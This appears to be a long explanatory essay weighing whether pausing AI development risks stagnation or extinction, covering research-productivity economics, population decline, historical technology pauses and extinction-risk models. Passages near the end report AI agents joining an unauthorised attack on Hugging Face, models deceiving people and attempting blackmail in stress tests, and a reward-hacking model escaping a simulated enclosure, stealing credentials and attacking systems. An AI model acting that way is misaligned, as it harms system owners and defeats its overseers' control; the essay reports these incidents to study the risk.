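Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that with a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later. AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would set progress back only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland stresses that these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

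If he is roughly right, even the legal waiting period would provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Competition from China makes a longer delay difficult. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States would lose that lead if it slowed down by two years and China didn't slow down at all. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but if they don't, a two-year delay needs China's cooperation.

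Lifland draws a more radical conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations fail and China keeps racing, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it must to stay ahead. Other technologies would remain free to advance during the pause.

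Some people who share Amodei's worries also criticize his strategy. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the field, though he believes the overall strategy has worked.

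Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, criticizes the plan from the opposite side. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about making the regulator trustworthy. Le Pogam also expects that only companies with large legal teams will be able to comply with the rules, which would protect those companies from newcomers. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure a new model's risks well. Lifland would still rather have the government make those judgements than let companies assess their own products.

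Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. They have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). A permanent ban is harder to defend than a pause to anyone who thinks superintelligence could eventually be safe, and over time it would face the enforcement problem that worries Thiel. But supporting the ban doesn't mean choosing general stagnation, because it would stop only superintelligence and leave medicine, energy and weaker AI alone.

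Any law may come too late to set the pace of AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that they could pass one but might meet resistance from the White House, since Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

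## Does slower progress end in stagnation?

A law that delayed AI by a few months, like the one Amodei wants, would be much more alarming if progress tended to stop once it slowed. Whether slower growth fades towards zero depends largely on how hard discoveries are to make and how many people are trying to make them.

### Discoveries are getting harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress in various fields with the research that went into it. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much growth.

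The 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues gives similar results for crops, medicine and the whole American economy. The crop rows show two versions of the calculation.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
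| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Breast cancer deaths, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 |
| All cancer deaths, by publications | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole economy by total factor productivity, the output per unit of labour and capital combined. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. America now has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

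The result is easy to overstate because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage. If a wheat field's yield rises by 50 kilograms every year, its percentage growth rate falls even though the annual gain stays the same. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

People also disagree about the cause. Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first. Bloom and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as companies doing research mainly to protect their market position or governments funding less basic science. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the cause is inherent in ideas. If bad institutions are to blame, better ones could restore some of the lost growth. But according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence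 in Science*, research productivity also fell at German firms, by 5.2% a year, almost exactly the American rate.

### What steady growth requires

Bloom and colleagues show that their findings broadly fit a simple equation:

(dA/dt) / A = c × S / A^h

The left side is the growth rate of technology, A. S is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and h measures how quickly discoveries get harder. (Economists usually write β for h, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner use β for the effectiveness of safety measures.) For the whole economy, the working paper puts h at 3.4, so each time technology doubles, a researcher adds only about a tenth as much to the growth rate as before. For chips, h is 0.2 and a doubling lowers a researcher's contribution by only 13%, but research productivity still fell fast because the industry advanced so fast.

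For growth to stay constant, S must rise as fast as A^h. In other words,

growth of technology = growth in the number of researchers / h.

At an h of 3.4, technology grows by 1.5% a year if research effort grows by about 5% a year, and by about 0.7% if research effort grows by 2.5%. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* stresses that harder discoveries alone don't end growth. A society could therefore choose to advance at half speed indefinitely, as long as its research effort kept growing. That contradicts premise 2 as accelerationists usually state it.

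But the number of researchers may stop growing, in which case technology would improve only as a power of time, t^(1/h). Jones cites a value of about 3 for h from the published version of the study, which gives an exponent of one third. If growth starts at 1.5% a year, it halves in about 22 years and falls to 0.27% after a century. After a thousand years, growth is 0.03% a year and technology is only 3.6 times as productive as today.

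We can roughly compare this exponent with the one civilisation needs to survive, though the comparison joins two separate models and is a finding of neither. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, technology has to grow faster than t^5. With a constant number of researchers it grows like t^0.33, or t^0.5 on a lower estimate of h, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Other assumptions don't easily change this result. Making safety measures far more effective lowers the required exponent towards 2 but never below it. To bring it below one third, extra consumption would also have to lose value much faster, with a γ above 4 instead of 1.5.

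So this model supports a weaker form of premise 2, in which progress fades if research effort stops growing. But going faster today would do little to prevent that. If all technology doubled overnight while the number of researchers stayed constant, the next discoveries would be eight times harder to make. After a thousand years, people would be only 5% ahead of where they would have been anyway.

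### A shrinking population

In most growth models, the population grows or at least holds steady. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if it shrinks. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Jones cites UN figures from 2019 showing that women in rich countries had 1.7 on average. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Dean Spears put the world average at 2.3, down from about five in 1950. In 2024, the UN projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall.

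A constant population, however small, will keep making discoveries, so living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. If the population instead shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the total number of discoveries has a ceiling, and living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

If productivity grows at 1% a year at first and the population falls by 1% a year, Jones's formula gives a ceiling 60–90% above today's income. The ceiling would be 170% above today's income if discoveries did not get harder. Jones writes that productivity takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling, but those times fit a population that falls by 0.5% a year, for which the ceiling is roughly two to two and a half times today's income. With a 1% annual decline in population, the formula gives 49 to 73 years.

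A government could pay people to have more children, but Jones finds that it might act too late. In his model, extra children benefit everyone because some of them will make discoveries. But once there is a great deal of knowledge and few people, one more person adds very little to that knowledge, so even a planner who wants the best for every generation lets the population shrink. In his example, a government can still return to lasting growth if it acts when productivity is growing by 0.25% a year, but not once that rate has fallen below about 0.1%.

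Jones says this is not a forecast. Fertility may recover if groups that have many children become a larger share of the population, and medicine might reduce mortality so much that the population grows anyway. The number of researchers can also rise for a long time while the population falls. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Aschenbrenner mentions the talented people who did not become researchers because China and India were poor or because women faced barriers.

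Those reserves are limited, though. Aschenbrenner also cites Jones's calculation that temporary sources account for 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s. For example, a country can move a larger share of its workers into research, but the share can't rise above 100%. If all the temporary sources ran out, growth would be about 0.3% a year even with a growing population.

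### Hanson's and MacAskill's warnings

Robin Hanson expects innovation to end more abruptly. He argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that the pace of innovation depends on the size of the world economy. If the economy shrinks to a tenth of its peak, people will make at most a tenth as many useful innovations per year as at the peak. Even when growth resumes, innovation won't return to its old pace until the economy regains its old size.

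*Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes Hanson's calculation that if women averaged one child each, every generation would be half the size of the one before, and humanity would die out about 33 generations, or 830 years, after a peak of ten billion. Hanson considers extinction unlikely. He worries more that innovation would stop and that people, who naturally resist change, would struggle to revive a culture of innovation after a long time without one.

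In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he now expects innovation to pause for several centuries, starting in about 40 years. He thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will eventually make the population grow again, so the stagnation would not be permanent. This prediction contradicts the 830-year calculation, which assumes that every group keeps having one child per woman for more than thirty generations.

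In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also worries that humanity could stagnate for a long time at a level of technology that makes catastrophe possible without providing the means to prevent it. The total risk depends on how long the stagnation lasts. Three centuries at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year would carry a 26% risk of catastrophe.

In these models, growth could slow noticeably within decades, but it would take centuries to nearly stop. Suppose productivity is growing by 1% a year in the mid-2080s, when the population starts to fall by 0.5% a year. With h at 3, productivity growth would not fall to 0.1% until around 2250.

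### Can AI replace the missing researchers?

Jones lists AI among the reasons the Empty Planet might never happen. The number of human researchers depends on births, but people can manufacture more computers. If AI could do research on its own, a richer society could build more of it, and the extra discoveries would make society richer still. Research effort could then grow even while the population fell.

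The required growth in research effort is large but not absurd. Doubling effort every 13 years means roughly a 200-fold increase over a century. If the number of human researchers halved in that time, AI would have to make each of them about 400 times as productive, or do the equivalent work without them. Chipmakers increased the number of transistors per chip by far more than that within fifty years.

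Sceptics can also use that comparison. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of a few million. Researchers gained computer simulations, the internet and instant access to the literature. Yet these tools didn't make up for harder problems, and research productivity in the economy continued to fall. An enthusiast can answer that those tools left the thinking to people, whereas AI may take over the thinking too.

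Whether AI can prevent stagnation depends largely on whether it can do all of the work of research or only most of it. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a project instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would be ten times faster. If discoveries kept getting harder at the same rate as in the past, that speedup would keep growth steady for about 43 years. Growth would then fade again unless AI took over more of the remaining tenth, which in medicine includes waiting to see whether patients recover.

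AI is playing a growing role in building its successors, which worries Amodei. This is evidence that AI can do valuable research, at least in a field where a computer can run many of the experiments, but it doesn't show whether AI can do the same for farming or cancer. In Bloom and colleagues' data, discoveries get harder much more slowly in chips than in crops. AI research could resemble chips, and its rapid progress would then be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

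Counting what AI produces won't settle the question either. AI could double the number of scientific papers, computer programs and candidate drugs without speeding up economic growth. By Bloom's measure, research productivity would then have halved, because twice the effort had produced the same growth. To show that AI is replacing the missing researchers, its supporters would need to find faster growth in total factor productivity, or in measures closer to people's lives, such as crop yields or cancer survival. New technologies often take years to affect these measures, so a lack of faster growth in 2026 wouldn't prove that AI had failed.

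Even if AI is the only way to avoid stagnation, people don't necessarily need it right now. Suppose all research, not just AI research, stopped for ten years while the population shrank by 1% a year. In Jones's model, with h at 3, this would lower the eventual ceiling on living standards by about 2.4%. Delaying AI by a year or two while other research continued would presumably lower it much less. The fear of stagnation is a good reason to want AI researchers within the next century or so and to oppose a permanent ban on them, but it is a poor reason to object to a short delay unless short delays tend to become permanent.

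### Do temporary restraints become permanent?

Biologists have paused research and resumed it before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create dangerous bacteria. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and patients could get it from 1982.

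Nuclear power had no such quick recovery. After 1978, American regulators approved no new power reactors for construction until 2012, though they had not imposed a moratorium. Costs had risen, demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had increased public opposition. Germany made a political decision to abandon nuclear power and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Accelerationists have good reason to cite this case, because an industry loses skilled workers and suppliers during a long halt, which makes restarting harder. But France built dozens of reactors after 1974 and still gets most of its electricity from them.

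In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise from sonic booms. The ban was still in force when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025. It had no end date and nobody had promised it would be brief, so it is an example of a permanent rule that outlived some of its reasons. Supersonic travel also faced other obstacles. Concorde flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and few people could afford the fare.

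The European Union's pause on genetically modified crops is the closest example of one that never fully ended. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Approvals then resumed, mostly for imported food and animal feed, but many European countries still don't let their farmers grow the crops. By the 2020s, EU farmers grew only one modified crop commercially, a type of insect-resistant maize. American farmers had by then switched almost all their corn and soybeans to modified varieties.

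Four cases can't establish how often restraints become permanent, but the differences between them are informative. The biologists had stopped a narrow set of experiments, wanted to resume, and had scheduled a meeting to decide how. The supersonic ban stayed in place until someone acted to remove it, and the people who would have benefited from faster flights had no strong reason to campaign. A pause on AI that expires on a fixed date unless governments renew it would be more like the biologists' pause, though frightened governments might keep renewing it.

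None of these restraints stopped technology in general, and three of them left other places free to carry on. France could build reactors after America had stopped, and American farmers could grow crops that Europeans rejected, so the places that held back could see what they had given up. A worldwide halt to AI would leave no country to compare with. It would also be harder for one country to end alone, which is what would make it effective as a safety measure.

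## Does faster progress raise or lower the chance of extinction?

Even a permanent pause would threaten humanity's survival only if stagnation puts a civilisation in real danger. Accelerationists believe that it does (premise 3), and that fast progress is less dangerous (premise 4).

### The danger of standing still

The extinction risk from natural dangers is the easiest to put a limit on, because people have lived with them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked out how high the yearly risk could be, given that humanity has survived until now. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, and at a constant risk of 1 in 14,000 a year it would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species, is about two million years old. At a constant risk of 1 in 870,000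 a year, it would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving to the present. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 870,000.

One objection is that our long survival might just be luck, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if our ancestors had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If nature were very dangerous, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, so their histories would be shorter than ours. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect raises the limit by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if science takes close to 200,000 years to appear in almost every case, which they find implausible.

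The risk of natural extinction is therefore a weak reason to hurry. If faster progress let people prevent all natural catastrophes a century sooner, it would remove about a 0.01% risk of extinction, assuming an annual risk of 1 in 870,000. A single new technology with a 0.02% chance of killing everyone would more than cancel that benefit.

The calculation leaves out dangers that people have created, such as nuclear weapons, which are much harder to estimate. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that humanity faces a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Most of that risk comes from technology that doesn't exist yet, including a one-in-ten chance from AI. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about 1 in 1,000 each. Together, these existing dangers come to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year, far below the 0.1% in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's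 example.

The difference matters for premise 3 because at 0.003% a year, a stagnant civilisation has a 97% chance of lasting 1,000 years, instead of 37%, and a 74% chance of lasting 10,000 years, instead of almost no chance. Ord's figures may be too low for a stagnant civilisation, because a halt in technology would not stop more countries from building nuclear weapons or more people from learning to alter viruses with today's tools.

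We can't tell from history which figure is closer to the truth. If the nuclear standoff had carried a 3% risk of extinction every year since 1949, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving until 2026. So our survival is weak evidence even against a risk a thousand times higher than Ord's estimate.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

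Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This would be a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. Sooner or later a student would have worked it out, and governments would have had to confiscate the world's batteries to prevent the destruction of its cities. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

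Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false.

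The hypothesis covers much more than extinction. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Extinction is much harder to cause. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to kill practically everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

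Bostrom argues that ending all invention is hardly realistic and would mean permanent stagnation, so he would rather people avoided particular inventions. Laser enrichment of uranium, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make bombs easier to build.

### When faster drawing changes the outcome

Suppose the hundredth ball in the urn is black and nothing can protect people from it. Drawing one ball a year would end civilisation in a century, and drawing two a year would end it in fifty years. Drawing faster changes only the date, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner found for experiments that are equally risky at any speed. Stopping after the ninety-ninth ball would save everyone, but nobody would know to stop then.

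Faster technological progress makes survival less likely if protection doesn't improve faster too. If countries need sixty years to learn how to jointly police a technology that would otherwise destroy civilisation, they survive if it is invented in year 100 but not if it is invented in year 50.

Faster progress can also help by ending a dangerous period sooner. Early in the Cold War, a country that struck first might have hoped to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure means of retaliation, partly because they had put missiles on submarines that were almost impossible to find. If that technology had arrived five years earlier, the most unstable period would have been shorter. A technology that made submarines easy to track could bring the instability back.

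Haste may also leave too little time to check for danger. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT, or 8 at most. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists made this mistake and not one about whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He asks what scientists should have done in 1945 if they had calculated a 1% chance that the test would kill everyone, and ten more years of study could have settled the question.

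The answer depends on how dangerous those ten years would have been. If the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% a year, waiting adds about 1% in total, which cancels the benefit of the study. If it was 0.003%, waiting adds only 0.03% and is clearly safer. But Bostrom points out that the Americans might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait.

### Clancy's estimate for engineered pandemics

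In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses forecasts about engineered viruses to examine whether faster science is worth the danger. He compares the normal course of events with a world that stops all science for one year. The pause delays the benefits of science, but it also delays by a year the start of a period in which small groups can make deadly new viruses, which he calls the "time of perils".

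He explains the trade-off through a parent who wants a child and a future grandchild to have good lives. Let U be the value of a lifetime, and let d be the extra yearly risk of death once the perils begin. A year of science exposes the child to one more dangerous year. If the child dies young, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2dU. The benefits arrive slowly and go to the grandchild. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which adds about 0.125% to the value of a life, and that it also lengthens life enough to add another 0.26%. The costs and benefits are equal when

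2d = 0.125% + 0.26%

which makes d about 0.2% a year. If the perils are worse than that, the parent should want science to pause.

The full model covers the whole world population and allows for delays. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 years to reach the average person, whereas a vircan spread around the world within weeks or months. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that something, most likely AI, changes the world so much that past trends stop being a useful guide. These refinements lower the break-even risk only a little, to between 0.13% and 0.15% a year.

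To estimate the actual risk, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which about 170 people debated threats to humanity and revised their forecasts. About half were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists, only 14 of whom worked on biosecurity. The first row of the table gives the tournament's median forecasts, and Clancy derived the other figures from the participants' answers.

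| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Extra yearly risk of death per person in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of human extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

If no pandemic can end civilisation, the benefits of science easily outweigh the danger. Clancy compares the specialists' figure of 0.0385% to an extra pandemic as deadly as covid-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years, but even that is less than a third of the break-even risk. In his preferred version of the model, if there were no perils, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. On the specialists' forecast, it would do 48 times as much.

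### Why extinction is the crux

Extinction changes the calculation because it also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the whole world's present well-being. His figures imply that a year of science is worth between 8 and 11 days of that well-being. On the specialists' forecast, it also adds a 1-in-4,375 risk of losing the future. The loss outweighs the gain if the future is worth more than about 95 years like the present one. On the superforecasters' forecast, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 such years. (A simpler version of the model raises these thresholds to about 470 and 91,000 years.)

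The economist Tyler Cowen once said that he expected billions of people to live on Earth for centuries more, but not for 50,000 years. Clancy thinks that someone with this view should take the specialists' estimate of extinction risk seriously but needn't worry much about the superforecasters' estimate. But if people in the future are ten times richer, each of their years counts for more than twice as much as one of ours. Ten thousand such years would be enough for the expected harm of faster science to outweigh its benefits, even if the superforecasters are right.

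These results depend on what ends the time of perils. In Clancy's main model, the perils last until something other than ordinary science transforms the world. Faster science doesn't make that happen sooner, so each year of faster science adds a year of danger. Better science could also make each dangerous year a little safer, but it would have to lower the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to offset the added year. Clancy's rough estimate of the reduction is only 0.26%.

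If science eventually provides the remedy, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, faster science can shorten the dangerous period. Clancy finds some support for this. American funding for medical research roughly follows the number of deaths each disease causes, and about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about covid-19. The biosecurity specialists also expected the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41% to 0.13% after 2050. But studying a disease doesn't guarantee a cure. Doctors identified AIDS in 1981 but had no highly effective treatment until 1996, and a virus capable of causing extinction might not leave researchers that long.

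Clancy himself thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. If the specialists are right, he sees even odds that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing down won't help. He also sees even odds that faster science would get people out of danger sooner. This gives

25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

as the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concludes that extinction is the main crux, but that the evidence for faster science making it more likely is weak. He therefore recommends speeding up science in general and reducing specific dangers as separate goals.

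Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance of being wrong can still matter if the mistake is bad enough. On his figures, that chance implies an expected extinction risk of about 0.0014% for each year of science. This risk outweighs the benefits for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than about 2,000 years like the present, unless the chance that faster science prevents extinction offsets it. Clancy declines to settle the question this way because he distrusts models applied so far beyond experience.

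### Superforecasters or specialists?

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks of extinction. He also suspects that the specialists are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI saw a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third put it at 0.01%, though such disasters are unrelated to AI. In an earlier study, experts' median estimates implied nearly three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there seems to have been only one.

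Later results weaken the case for this preference. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. If we give the two groups even odds of being right about extinction, Clancy's 6% becomes about 12%.

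### Forecasts for AI

Clancy leaves AI out of his estimate because large companies drive its progress, whereas most basic research in biology happens at universities. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists an 8.6% chance, of the gold-medal result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assumed slow progress, though it doesn't prove that either group underestimated the danger.

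Some people now give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That averages just over 1% a year, about 46 times the specialists' figure for engineered viruses. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for research that led to modern AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

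These are the opinions of individuals, and people who fear AI are more likely to work on making it safe. A forecast of extinction also isn't enough to decide whether to slow down, because that depends on whether delay would lower the risk.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Many of them may expect delay to reduce the danger, but people can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

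### Does delay make AI safer?

Bostrom's formula for the best launch date depends on how quickly the risk falls while people wait. Nobody has measured that rate, and the events of 2026 fit two very different rates.

One argument for slowing down is that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it, so delay would let safety research catch up. The forecasters' mistakes about AI fit this view, since anyone who had planned safety work around their predictions would have started too late. Hubinger says researchers don't yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do what people intend, and aren't clearly on track to find one. Control also failed in the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, according to Insider.gr's Greek report on a Bloomberg analysis.

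The other answer is that people learn to control powerful AI by working with it. Researchers at Anthropic have seen models deceive people in stress tests and attempt blackmail in simulations. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, on a model trained in a setting where it could cheat to earn rewards. During a test of its hacking skills, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole login details and attacked computer systems to complete its task. Researchers could hardly have studied this fault in a model too weak to break out. Amodei makes the same point about the models of 2023.

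Both answers may be partly right. If so, a delay helps most after a company has built a model worth studying and before it builds the next one. Bostrom similarly recommends pausing once AGI exists.

The pauses at AI companies are weak evidence for either answer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Those pauses are long enough to fix a poorly isolated test computer or start monitoring agents more closely, but very short for a problem that researchers don't yet have a plan to solve. Nobody knows what the same models would have done without them, either.

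Companies could learn more by giving the same tests to models from before and after a pause, and publishing how often each acted without permission. Even a clear improvement might be misleading, because a newer model might be better at hiding what it does. Insider.gr quotes the analyst Michael Deng, who notes OpenAI's claim that its latest model is safer than earlier ones but thinks the model may also be less transparent.

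The incidents support one step in the argument, that agents with an ordinary task may do serious harm that nobody authorised, but they can't show how likely AI is to cause extinction. To kill everyone, AI would also have to act in the physical world. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a project would probably fail, because a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. He cites the difficulty of drug design as evidence.

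Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. Nobody can fully test a prediction of extinction within ten years until the ten years are over, but people can test parts of it sooner. People worried about AI had long predicted events like the break-in at Hugging Face. If much more capable agents still can't carry out a long project in the physical world without human help, that will be evidence for the sceptics. Hubinger himself considers the risk from today's models low, and his warning concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

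## Can society hold together under fast change?

Even if it killed no one, fast progress could cause the stagnation it was meant to prevent by breaking the things it depends on. Laboratories need electricity and trained staff, and companies need customers, courts that enforce contracts and banks that people trust. The argument for speed assumes that all of these keep working while technology changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model cannot show such a breakdown, because it has an all-wise planner and leaves out events such as riots and bank runs.

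### Building more and inventing the unknown

The risk researcher David Manheim makes this objection in his 2025 essay "The Fragility of Naive Dynamism". He agrees with accelerationists that building houses, power lines and ports is almost always good, and that governments obstruct far too much of it. But accelerationists also use the word "progress" for pushing forward AI and synthetic biology, which could change society in ways nobody can foresee. A new block of flats brings lower rents and fuller schools, both of which city councils have dealt with before, whereas an AI that could do most jobs might change wages, elections and warfare within a few years of each other.

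Evidence for building more is therefore not evidence for developing new technology. If a planning rule makes housing expensive, that is a good reason to repeal it, but we can't infer from that whether a rule on testing AI is also a mistake.

Manheim's worry about speed comes from game theory. People cooperate when they expect to deal with each other again under rules they understand. Take a textbook example (the numbers are not his). Two traders each earn 3 from every honest deal. One of them can cheat and earn 5 once, but after that neither trusts the other and each earns only 1 per deal. If q is the chance that the next deal takes place under the same rules, honesty pays when

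3 / (1 − q) ≥ 5 + q / (1 − q)

which is true if q is at least ½. At a q of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Rapid technological change lowers q, because the other trader's business may not exist next year. The example exaggerates the problem, since a reputation for honesty often survives a change in the rules. Manheim thinks very fast change can also make it worse, because people may no longer know what they stand to gain or lose.

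Manheim is answering admirers of the writer Virginia Postrel, whose 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* defended constant experiment and competition against central control. Postrel wanted people to be able to make lasting, enforceable commitments and set up competing systems of rules. Manheim points out that such systems take time to develop. He also makes a comparison with biology, where a species needs some mutation to adapt, but the best mutation rate falls as organisms become more complex.

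Manheim's distinction is hard to apply in advance. In 1900 the car looked like a faster horse, yet by his own account it helped bring about the sexual revolution by letting young couples get away from their neighbours. He accepts that technologies differ by degree, and his practical advice concerns only the most extreme ones. He wants society to actively choose whether to build AI smarter than humans, while people keep building houses and railways. He doesn't explain how a society would make that choice.

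### When institutions no longer need people

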